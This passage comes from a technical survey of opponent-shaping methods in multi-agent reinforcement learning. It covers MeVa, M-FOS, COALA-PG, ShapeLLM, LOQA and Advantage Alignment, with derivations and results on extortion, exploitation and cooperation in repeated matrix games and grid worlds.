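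MeVa succeeds here because it leaves a stable fixed point, and Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that, like LOLA, it doesn't preserve the equilibria of the original game. They did not test it on the Tandem game, where leaving is harmful, but the meta-value there is simple enough to work out by hand. If m is the factor by which each learning step shrinks the distance to the resting point, the players' forces come to rest at

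$$x+y=1+\frac{2\eta\Gamma}{1-\Gamma m^2},\qquad (1-m)(1-\Gamma m^2)=4\eta(1-\Gamma).$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Meta-discount rate Γ | Resting value of x + y | Summed losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | 3.28 |

Exact LOLA's summed losses at the same rate were 0.82, so far-sighted MeVa agents do worse. A false forecast can't be the cause this time. Suppose the players are at rest and the first pushes one unit harder. Both then ease off by equal amounts until the sum returns to its resting value, which leaves the first player half a unit ahead of where it started and the second half a unit behind. The advantage remains after the wasted effort ends, so a more patient player has more reason to push. Both players reason this way, so neither gets ahead and both waste more effort. Looking further ahead helps when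 the players want to reach the same place, as in the Logistic Game, but can hurt when each tries to make the other give way.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Cooijmans and colleagues then ran a tournament on three repeated matrix games with five-parameter policies and exact returns. The opponents were naive learners, LOLA agents, other MeVa agents and M-MAML agents, which train a favourable starting policy and then learn naively. For each game, they trained 10 MeVa networks against each kind of opponent, except that M-MAML agents faced the networks trained against naive learners. Each pairing covered 1,024 pairs of policies and 300 learning steps, with Γ = 0.95. The table gives MeVa's return per round, followed by its opponent's:

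| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55, −2.00 | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.96, −0.98 |
| LOLA | −1.15, −1.03 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.23, 0.14 |
| M-MAML | −0.53, −1.99 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.17, −0.91 |
| MeVa | −1.05, −1.05 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.08, −0.08 |

Against MeVa, a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma earns −2.00, the payoff of permanent mutual defection, yet it cooperates nearly all the time. MeVa gets this result through extortion. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average returns, whatever the other does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their proof. An extortion strategy enforces

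$$V^1+2=\chi\,(V^2+2),$$

where V¹ and V² are average returns per round without discounting, and χ is greater than 1. Each side of the equation measures a player's surplus over mutual defection, so the extortioner's surplus is always χ times its opponent's. At χ = 1 the returns are equal, and tit-for-tat enforces that relation.

With χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. An opponent that always cooperates gets −1.57 and the extortioner gets −0.71, for surpluses of 0.43 and 1.29 respectively. An opponent that always defects gets −2, so a self-interested opponent cooperates even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

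As χ grows, the probability of 5/7 falls towards ½, which is the break-even gap under the rule in the first section when there is no discounting. In this limit the extortioner gets −0.5 and the opponent −2, almost exactly what MeVa and the naive learner get. Cooijmans and colleagues tracked MeVa's policy during learning by plotting its returns from play against random opponents. The policy became extortionate almost immediately and then approached extreme extortion, apparently by exploiting how the naive learner was changing.

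LOLA agents resisted extortion and earned slightly more than MeVa (−1.03 to −1.15), although one sentence in the paper reads as if MeVa had extorted them.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other to zero surplus, which here means −2 each. MeVa agents avoid this and average −1.05 against each other. But the networks that cooperate with copies are different from the networks that extort naive learners, so the tournament doesn't show that a single agent can tell which kind of opponent it faces. That ability matters outside a tournament. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies such as extortion evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise each other.

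### Exploitation in matching pennies

In matching pennies, MeVa's return of 0.30 against LOLA means it wins about 65% of rounds. MeVa has to keep changing its policy to stay ahead of its opponent's learning, since a learning opponent would adapt to any fixed policy. Extortion can't explain the wins, because the game is zero-sum and neither player has anything to offer in return for compliance.

M-FOS, which chooses whole new policies instead of taking small steps, gained less here, earning 0.20 against naive learners and 0.19 against LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned −0.56 against naive learners, about the same as MeVa. Cooijmans and colleagues did not play M-FOS against MeVa because they saw no clearly fair way to train each method against the other.

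Cooijmans and colleagues also found an error in the original M-FOS comparison. In matching pennies, a policy that does well in one seat does equally badly in the other, but the M-FOS experiments trained M-MAML for one seat and tested it in the other. They call the resulting M-MAML figures meaningless and trained separate versions for each seat.

### Why MeVa stayed small

All of these results use exact returns and policies with one or five parameters. Like COLA's networks, MeVa's network takes every player's full parameter vector as input, so it has the same difficulty with large policies. Memory is also a problem. With a million parameters per player, storing just the policy parameters over ten learning steps for a batch of 128 policy pairs would take about 10 gigabytes.

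The agent also needs to read the opponent's parameters during training. Cooijmans and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that developers could train the policies together and then deploy them without further learning. This works when a developer controls all the training partners, but not when the agent meets unfamiliar opponents that are still learning. The meta-discount rate is also hard to choose, because its effect depends on the learning rate and how the policies are parameterised.

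The paper proposes policy fingerprinting as a way to scale up. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes the method, which feeds a fixed set of probe states to a policy network, joins the outputs into one vector, and uses that vector in place of the parameters. With 20 probe states and 5 actions, two policies of any size would reduce to 200 numbers. The process is differentiable, so an agent could still compute the meta-value's gradient with respect to its own parameters, and training can adjust the probe states to make them more informative. Policies that behave alike on the probe states would also get the same meta-value, even if their parameters differ.

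MeVa appears to have no published version that uses fingerprints or works with neural-network policies. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still describe it as requiring access to both players' parameters and a separate fit for each game, and they did not include it in their tournament. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and Courville moved on to LOQA and then Advantage Alignment, which use the values of actions instead of the values of whole policies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) used Advantage Alignment as its shaping method for a larger simulation.

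## Training on whole learning histories: M-FOS, COALA-PG and ShapeLLM

MeVa avoids second derivatives, but its network must take every parameter of both policies as input. Another approach treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment. If each training episode spans many games, and the opponent updates its policy between them, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for steering those updates in its favor. This works without differentiating the opponent's learning rule, or even knowing what it is.

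### M-FOS

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, applied this idea in M-FOS. Like MeVa, M-FOS plays the meta-game, but each of its moves is a whole new policy. A meta-policy μ chooses the moves so as to maximise the sum of returns over a meta-episode, which is a series of games with an opponent update after each one:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big],\qquad \theta^1_{t+1}\sim\mu(\cdot\mid\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),\qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t).$$

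Here f is whatever learning rule the opponent uses. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each policy is five numbers, and μ is a small network that takes both players' current policies as input and outputs a distribution over the agent's next policy. Each meta-episode in this game contains 100 opponent updates.

This doesn't work for large policies, so the Coin Game version has two networks. One reads the games from the last episode and outputs a short vector, which the other takes as an extra input while it plays. This version uses only the opponent's actions, not its parameters.

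Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks, keeps the best and uses no derivatives at all. The table gives M-FOS's return per round in the prisoner's dilemma, followed by its opponent's:

| Opponent | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with genetic algorithm |
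|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The paper's main comparison reports the better result for each opponent, so its figures against naive learners and LOLA come from different training methods. M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues describe as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, did so only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA scored about the same.

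Extortion alone can't explain the naive learner's score of −2.14, because an opponent that always defects gets at least −2. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner takes one gradient step at a time and is always adapting to M-FOS's previous policy. This alternation failed against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play the best response to it. M-FOS then learned something close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy and earned −0.71.

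In Chicken, LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94. M-FOS had to start from a random policy, and after a single update LOLA had committed to driving straight. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA, since neither differentiates the other's update. But this is naive learning in the meta-game, and it can reach poor outcomes for the same reasons. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 each.

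### Shaper

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), Khan, Willi and colleagues merged M-FOS's two networks into one recurrent network, called Shaper. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the meta-episode, so it can hold both the opponent's recent moves, which the agent needs for reciprocity, and changes in the opponent's behaviour over many updates, which the agent needs for shaping. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode against naive learners and M-FOS earned 15.5 when both were trained with evolutionary search. M-FOS trained with reinforcement learning earned only 7.4, and Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary methods worked in games this long.

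They also found that the Coin Game is a weak test of shaping. A simpler method with no memory earned 5.4 there against naive learners, more than Shaper's 4.6.

### Deriving COALA-PG

Evolutionary search ignores which actions led to which rewards, so a working policy gradient should learn more from each game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues derived one, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

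Real learners usually update from a batch of games. Suppose the agent and its opponent play B games in parallel. A meta-episode consists of M episodes of T rounds in each game, and the opponent updates once after every episode. The agent's objective is its total reward, averaged over the batch:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}r^b_l\Big].$$

The index l counts rounds from the start of the meta-episode and does not restart with each episode. The agent chooses its action in game b based on everything it has seen in that game since the meta-episode began, and z is the score of that action.

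The probability of a whole meta-episode is a long product. Some of its factors are the probabilities of the agent's actions. The rest describe how the environment responds, including the opponent's moves and its updates. Given what has happened so far, these responses don't depend on θ¹, so they vanish when we differentiate the logarithm of the product. Only the agent's scores remain:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{b,l}z^b_l\Big)\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b,l}r^b_l\Big)\Big].$$

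Many of the products in this expression average to zero. An action can't affect rewards that came before it. Nor can it affect the other games during the current episode, because the opponent hasn't updated yet. Dropping these products gives COALA-PG, where e(l) is the last round of the episode that contains round l:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b,l}z^b_l\Big(\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{k=l}^{e(l)}r^b_k}_{\text{this episode, this game}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b'}\sum_{k>e(l)}r^{b'}_k}_{\text{later episodes, all games}}\Big)\Big].$$

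The second part of the bracket has the same role as LOLA's shaping term. If cooperating now leads the opponent to cooperate more after its next update, later rewards are higher, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. LOLA calculates this effect from the mixed second derivative, while COALA-PG measures it by trying different actions and recording what follows.

The estimate is unbiased because the equation is exact. The equation holds for any opponent learning rule, even a random or non-differentiable one, as long as the rule stays the same across meta-episodes.

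### Why the batch matters

Suppose B is 16 and cooperating once costs the agent 1 point. If the agent cooperated in all 16 games, the opponent's update would raise the agent's later return by 4 points per game. The opponent averages its gradient over the batch, so cooperating in just one game raises the agent's later return by about 0.25 points in each of the 16 games. Averaged over the batch, the cost is 1/16 of a point and the gain is about 0.25 points, so cooperating is worthwhile.

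Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed M-FOS's policy gradient from the published code and found that it wrongly omits the factor 1/B on rewards from the current episode. In the example, the lost reward counts as 1 and the later gain as 0.25, so the agent learns to defect. Applying an ordinary policy gradient to each game separately also teaches the agent to defect, because it credits the action with the later gain in only one game. The error doesn't affect M-FOS's results in the matrix games, because Lu and colleagues used exact returns there.

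COALA-PG's gradient estimates are still noisy. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described below, an action in the first of 20 episodes gets credit for 3,040 later rewards across the batch, most of which it barely affects. Meulemans and colleagues write that the plain estimator has "prohibitively large variance", so they subtract a critic's estimates from the returns.

The agent also has to use a long record of play to work out how its opponent is learning. For this, Meulemans and colleagues chose Hawk, a recurrent network whose running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the length of the record. Each copy of the network receives input only from its own game, so the agent can later play a single game against another learning-aware agent.

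COALA-PG includes a close relative of LOLA as a special case. This case arises when the agent remembers only the current episode and the naive learners start each meta-episode with the other agents' current parameters. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG then follows the gradient of the agent's return summed over the opponent's successive updates. LOLA-DiCE instead counts only the return after the last update and assumes that the opponent follows its exact gradient, without sampling noise. However, LOLA-DiCE's derivatives carry more detailed information when the agent's model of the opponent is accurate.

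### When learning-aware agents cooperate

An agent trained this way learns to exploit naive learners, so it isn't obvious why two such agents would cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues studied this in the prisoner's dilemma with five-number policies and exact gradients, which ruled out sampling noise as a possible cause. Their payoffs are each 2 higher than those used earlier, so mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

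Agents that faced only naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both learned to cooperate. An extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating, though not generously, so each had a reason to cooperate more.

Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other never stopped defecting. A learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed during a meta-episode, so its partner never sees it learn and gets no evidence that reciprocity would change its behaviour. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents did learn to cooperate. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents an incentive to stop defecting, and the other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to stop extorting.

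In these mixed groups, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that always defects would do better if it sometimes rewarded a naive learner's cooperation. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, since other policies can shape naive learners faster. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains why LOLA-DiCE agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned low returns when they looked 20 ahead. Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of the 20-step policies, and the policy extorted it. The low returns therefore came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

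LOLA's imagined naive learner starts from the real opponent's parameters. After one or two steps it still plays much like another LOLA agent, so the agent learns to deal with both naive learners and LOLA agents, but this resemblance is gone after 20 steps. Adding some of the naive gradient, which is based on the opponent as it is now, improved the returns of the 20-step agents. LOLA's short look-ahead helps LOLA agents cooperate in this game, though it is usually listed as a weakness.

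### Results from sampled play, and their cost

Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on sampled games of the prisoner's dilemma. Three-quarters of the opponents were naive learners, and the agents had to infer from play which kind they faced. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same network learned to defect when trained with M-FOS's policy gradient. When a COALA-PG agent trained alongside an M-FOS agent, they earned 0.850 and 0.853, close to the 1 that full cooperation earns. So a COALA-PG agent can get an M-FOS agent to cooperate, which M-FOS agents don't learn to do with each other.

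The harder test was CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning takes time, so each player would rather leave it to the other. Players can also "zap" each other, which usually freezes the target for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less, and the naive learners earned more against them than against agents trained by the other methods. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly among themselves than the other methods' agents did.

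All this takes a great deal of play. These totals, calculated from the published settings, are for one learning-aware agent:

| Experiment | Opponent updates per meta-episode | Rounds in each game | Total rounds of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 200 | 1.2 billion |
| CleanUp-lite, naive opponents | 100 | 6,400 | 315 billion |
| CleanUp-lite, mixed group | 5 | 320 | 315 billion |

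Naive learners need more than five updates to learn CleanUp-lite from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues started those in the mixed group as copies of the current learning-aware agents. This saves time, but the learning-aware agent then practises against opponents that already play well, and it sees only a little of their learning.

M-FOS remains resource-intensive even with a simpler meta-policy. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) studies a version of M-FOS that stores the value of every meta-game move in a table. Even if each policy parameter could take only three values, the table for the prisoner's dilemma would need more than 14 million entries.

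Training also requires opponents that can be reset. The agent meets a new learner in every meta-episode and gradually discovers how such learners respond, while each learner meets the agent for only one meta-episode. Meulemans and colleagues considered a comparison with LOLA unfair for this reason, so they did not test COALA-PG against it. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it does naive learners. Outside a simulator, an agent may meet a given opponent only once, and no one can reset that opponent.

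### ShapeLLM

Shaper depends on a recurrent memory, which the transformers behind most language models don't have. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, introduces ShapeLLM, which replaces this memory with text. The shaper's prompt contains the rules, the last pair of moves and a count of every outcome so far in the meta-episode, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The counts keep the prompt short however long play continues, but they don't record the order of events.

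Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each chose its move by producing a single token. They played five games in parallel, with five episodes of 20 rounds in each. The opponent was a naive learner whose prompt contained only the rules and the last pair of moves. It updated with PPO after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the meta-episode. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average payoffs per round:

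| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered payoffs | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting hare alone is safer. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, while the shaper always led its opponent to the better outcome. The last row is weaker evidence about self-interested agents, because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation.

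The first result is the most extreme. The opponent earned 0.10, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. This held whether its initial probability of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%. Possibly, a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so has little chance to learn that defecting earns more. If so, the result depends partly on how little the opponent explores, and an opponent that kept experimenting might learn to defect.

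Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not make it a shaper, so the longer training horizon matters too. The study didn't pair two shapers, and shapers trained only against naive learners tend to become extortioners, so its results don't show how two language-model shapers would treat each other.

### Cooperation through in-context learning

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a follow-up from the same Google team as COALA-PG, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the naive learners. They trained sequence models on the prisoner's dilemma in single episodes of 100 rounds. Half the opponents were other learning agents, and half were random memory-one policies that never changed. The agents didn't know which they faced, so to do well they had to identify the opponent and adapt to it during the episode. This is in-context learning, in which a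 network changes its behaviour in response to what it has seen while its weights stay fixed.

If an agent adapts during an episode, other agents can shape it within that episode. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the fixed policies and trained a new agent against it, which learned extortion. When two such extortioners then trained together, they learned to cooperate, as in the COALA-PG experiments. In this setup, the same network is both the fast learner that others can shape and the slow learner that shapes them.

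Over 10 training runs, agents from the mixed pool learned to cooperate, both with a standard policy-gradient method and with a new one based on predicting the course of play. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start who their opponent was, the agents learned to defect. These agents no longer needed to adapt during the episode, so their partners had little to influence. Agents also defected when they trained only against another learning agent, although this test removed both the fixed opponents and the initial training on random policies.

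This approach needs much shorter episodes than COALA-PG, and opponents don't have to update their weights during them. It still depends on the choice of training partners, and Weis and colleagues tested it only on the prisoner's dilemma. A pool of random policies, each defined by five numbers, covers that game well. In a game like CleanUp-lite, most random policies would hardly play, so someone would have to build a useful range of opponents first.

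## LOQA: influencing the opponent through its action values

COALA-PG and its relatives need billions of rounds of play because the agent has to watch its opponents learn. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) replaces the opponent's learning process with an assumption about its result, that the opponent will more often take the actions that are worth more to it. In the conference talk *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) explained this choice by pointing to a problem with LOLA, which has to simulate a large learning step to predict where the opponent is heading. One large gradient step poorly predicts how a neural network learns, and differentiating through many small ones takes a lot of computation.

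### The opponent as a softmax

Let Q²(s, b) be the return the opponent can expect if it takes action b in state s and both players then follow their current policies. LOQA models the opponent's policy as a softmax over these action values:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

If the opponent has two actions with values 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the first value by 0.5 changes these to 0.82 and 0.18. The agent can change the opponent's action values because the opponent's later rewards depend on how the agent replies.

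The cut-down prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA section shows the effect. The agent cooperates with probability g after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. Cooperating costs the opponent 1 point now and brings back 2g in the next round, so its value exceeds that of defecting by 2g − 1. If the opponent follows the softmax, the outcomes are:

| g | Value of cooperating minus value of defecting | Opponent's chance of cooperating | Agent's return per round |
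|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.25 |
| 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.61 | −1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −1.27 |

The LOQA agent gains by reciprocating from the start. A LOLA agent in the same game began to reciprocate only if its look-ahead rate was above ⅛, but LOQA has no look-ahead rate to choose.

The scale of the rewards matters instead. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the players' incentives unchanged, but it makes the softmax opponent far more sensitive to differences in payoff. The agent then does best at g = 0.66, where the opponent cooperates 96% of the time. An agent that expects a sensitive opponent can therefore reciprocate less, which moves its policy closer to extortion.

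*Best Response Shaping* (2024), by Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, introduced a related method that inspired LOQA. It trains a "detective" network to approximate the best response to whatever policy the agent has, and trains the agent by differentiating through the detective's choices. In the Coin Game, a tree-search opponent gained by defecting against POLA agents but not against agents trained with this method. But each training run took 48 hours on half of an Nvidia A100 GPU.

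### The extra term in the policy gradient

As in the derivation of COALA-PG, the probability of a whole game is a product, and a naive learner differentiates only the factors that are its own action probabilities.

LOQA puts the softmax π̂² in place of the opponent's policy. The softmax depends on θ¹ through the opponent's action values, so the opponent's factors no longer drop out:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\Big(\underbrace{z_t}_{\text{own action}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{shaping term}}\Big)\Big].$$

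As before, A¹ is the agent's advantage and z is the score of its action. The shaping term works like the ordinary one, but for the opponent's actions. If an opponent's action turned out well for the agent, the agent changes its policy to make that action more attractive to the opponent. The formula is approximate because the games are played with the opponent's real policy, but the derivative is computed from the softmax model of it.

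Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)-\sum_b\hat\pi^2(b\mid s_t)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b),$$

so an action becomes more likely when its value rises by more than the average.

### One game as the estimate

To find how its policy affects Q², the agent could return to every state it visited, try each of the opponent's actions and play many games from there. LOQA uses the rest of the game that the players have already finished. The opponent's discounted rewards from step t onwards are one sample of Q²(s_t, b_t), and the gradient of that value has the estimate

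$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}\,r^2_k\sum_{t<j\le k}z_j .$$

The formula links each of the opponent's later rewards to the agent's replies that came before it. If the opponent defects, which hurts the agent, and then receives high rewards, the update makes the replies that led to those rewards less likely, so defection brings the opponent less reward in future.

A single game gives a noisy estimate, and Aghajohari and colleagues found that the plain version performed poorly, so they used Loaded DiCE to reduce the noise. LOQA is a first-order method because its agent differentiates the DiCE objective only once. It needs the gradient of the opponent's value, whereas a LOLA agent needs the gradient of the opponent's gradient.

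The finished game contains rewards for only one of the opponent's possible actions at each step, the one it took. The values of the others come from a critic, a separate network with its own weights. The agent's policy influenced the games that trained this critic, but θ¹ does not appear in the critic's formula, so automatic differentiation finds no connection. LOQA therefore puts the sampled return into the softmax for the action taken and treats the critic's values for the others as constants. Duque and colleagues show that the gradient then simplifies to

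$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t).$$

For the action with probability 0.73 in the example, the factor in front is 0.27. This factor approaches zero as the opponent becomes certain to take the action, because the action's probability can then increase only slightly.

This shortcut changes the update. Suppose the opponent has two actions, b₁ and b₂, and plays b₁, the better one for the agent, with probability p. Averaged over many games, the full softmax gradient is proportional to ∇Q²(b₁) − ∇Q²(b₂), while LOQA's is proportional to (1 − p)∇Q²(b₁) − p∇Q²(b₂). At p = ½, the two gradients point in the same direction and LOQA's is half as large. At other values of p, LOQA also responds to changes in the agent's policy that raise both values equally, even though these don't affect the opponent's choice.

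### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues trained policies defined by five numbers for about 15 minutes on one A100, using batches of 2,048 games of 50 rounds. The agent learned something close to tit-for-tat, but its probabilities of cooperating stayed some way from 0 and 1. They suggest two causes. A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, so the modelled opponent never becomes fully reliable. Also, once both players always cooperate, the games contain few defections to learn from, and the agent becomes less likely to retaliate.

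In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, the policies were recurrent neural networks that could remember the whole game. Over 10 training runs, LOQA agents earned a reward of about 0.3 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. They also defended themselves against an opponent that takes every coin, earning −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. Best Response Shaping reports that an agent that never retaliates gets about −0.31 against this opponent.

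Each agent trained against itself and against its own past versions, stored in a buffer of up to 10,000. Removing either self-play or the buffer made the agents somewhat less cooperative with each other or easier to exploit, but they still learned to reciprocate.

### Running time and grid size

The paper reports two training times for LOQA on the 3×3 grid, both on one A100. In the main text, LOQA trains in 2 hours with batches of 8,192 games, compared with 8 hours for POLA. In the appendix, it trains in 15 minutes with batches of 512. LOQA is therefore 4 to 32 times faster than POLA, depending on which figure applies.

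LOQA trains faster than POLA because it uses far fewer games per update. Its 15-minute run consisted of 6,000 updates of 512 games each, or about 3 million games in total, whereas POLA uses 1.2 million games for a single update.

Aghajohari and colleagues then compared LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids from 3×3 to 7×7, with three runs per method. Larger grids make reciprocity harder to discover, because an agent that has lost a coin may need several steps to retaliate and is unlikely to do so by chance. Each LOQA and POLA run used a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, with a limit of 2 hours for LOQA and 10 hours for POLA.

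Players on a larger grid collect fewer coins per step, so the comparison multiplies returns by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin. This is 2 on the 3×3 grid, whose edges wrap around, and 6 on the 7×7 grid. A run passes a threshold the first time it meets both of these conditions:

| Threshold | Adjusted return against each other | Adjusted return against always defect |
|---|---|---|
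| Weak | at least 0.05 | at least −1.2 |
| Medium | at least 0.1 | at least −0.5 |
| Strong | at least 0.2 | at least −0.2 |

Every LOQA run passed the strong threshold on grids up to 6×6, and two of three runs passed it on the 7×7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any grid larger than 3×3. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster than the other methods.

The thresholds are easier to meet than their names suggest. On the 3×3 grid, the strong threshold requires a combined reward of only 0.1 per step, less than a third of what full cooperation earns. An agent that always cooperates would pass the weak threshold, since its −0.31 against a constant defector becomes −0.62 after the adjustment, so only the medium and strong thresholds test for reciprocity. Aghajohari and colleagues chose the levels based on the results. They set the weak and medium thresholds so that every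 method would pass, and set the strong one high because LOQA did so well on large grids.

POLA and M-FOS might have done better with more tuning, since they ran on every grid with the settings from their public code. LOQA also kept its 3×3 settings, except for a larger batch of 2,048 to reduce noise. M-FOS is also hard to compare with LOQA because, as Aghajohari and colleagues noted in the Best Response Shaping paper, it plays a different game in which it adapts over a series of episodes, while their methods learn a single policy. The comparison is good evidence that LOQA needs much less computation than POLA, but weaker evidence that POLA can't learn to reciprocate on larger grids.

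### What LOQA assumes about the opponent

LOQA needs the opponent's action values, but not the opponent's parameters or learning rate. The agent can get the action values from the opponent's own critic or learn a critic for the opponent, which requires seeing the opponent's rewards. Self-play made this easy in the experiments, because the opponent was a current or past version of the agent and had the same objective. In their talk, Aghajohari and colleagues list unknown opponent rewards and games for more than two players among the problems they had not solved.

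The softmax is also a rough description of most learners, including LOQA agents. A LOQA agent chooses its actions with a policy network trained by policy gradient, not by applying a softmax to its critic. Two LOQA agents therefore model each other inaccurately, so LOQA, like LOLA, lacks consistency. Their success in the Coin Game suggests that an agent can shape its opponent with a rough model, as long as the opponent shifts towards actions that become more valuable. An opponent that ignores action values will not respond to the agent's influence, and the shaping term will push the agent towards replies that bring it no benefit.

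*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also aims to change the opponent's action values. It gives the agent an extra reward for influencing those values in the right direction, instead of differentiating through a model of the opponent's policy.

Finally, LOQA needs a discrete set of actions. The denominator of the softmax adds up one term for each action, which is easy when the opponent chooses among a few moves on a grid. If the opponent instead chooses a price or a steering angle, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many actions, and so does the average in the softmax gradient:

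$$\int\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b)\,db .$$

Duque and colleagues call this integral intractable and conclude that LOQA is hard to scale to continuous actions. Advantage Alignment avoids the problem by leaving the denominator out of the derivative.

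## Advantage Alignment: shaping by multiplying advantages

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, multiplies each of the agent's scores by a number computed from both players' advantages. It drops the softmax denominator that makes LOQA hard to use with continuous actions. Unlike LOLA, it does not differentiate the opponent's learning step, and unlike LOQA, it does not differentiate a model of the opponent's policy.

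### Two assumptions about the opponent

The derivation assumes that the opponent learns to maximise its own expected return, and that it chooses actions by the rule

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q^2(s,b)\big),$$

where Q²(s, b) is the opponent's expected return from action b, averaged over the agent's simultaneous move. This is LOQA's opponent model with one addition, the number β, which sets how strongly the opponent favours better actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the opponent picks the better one with probability 0.57 at β = 0.3, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3.

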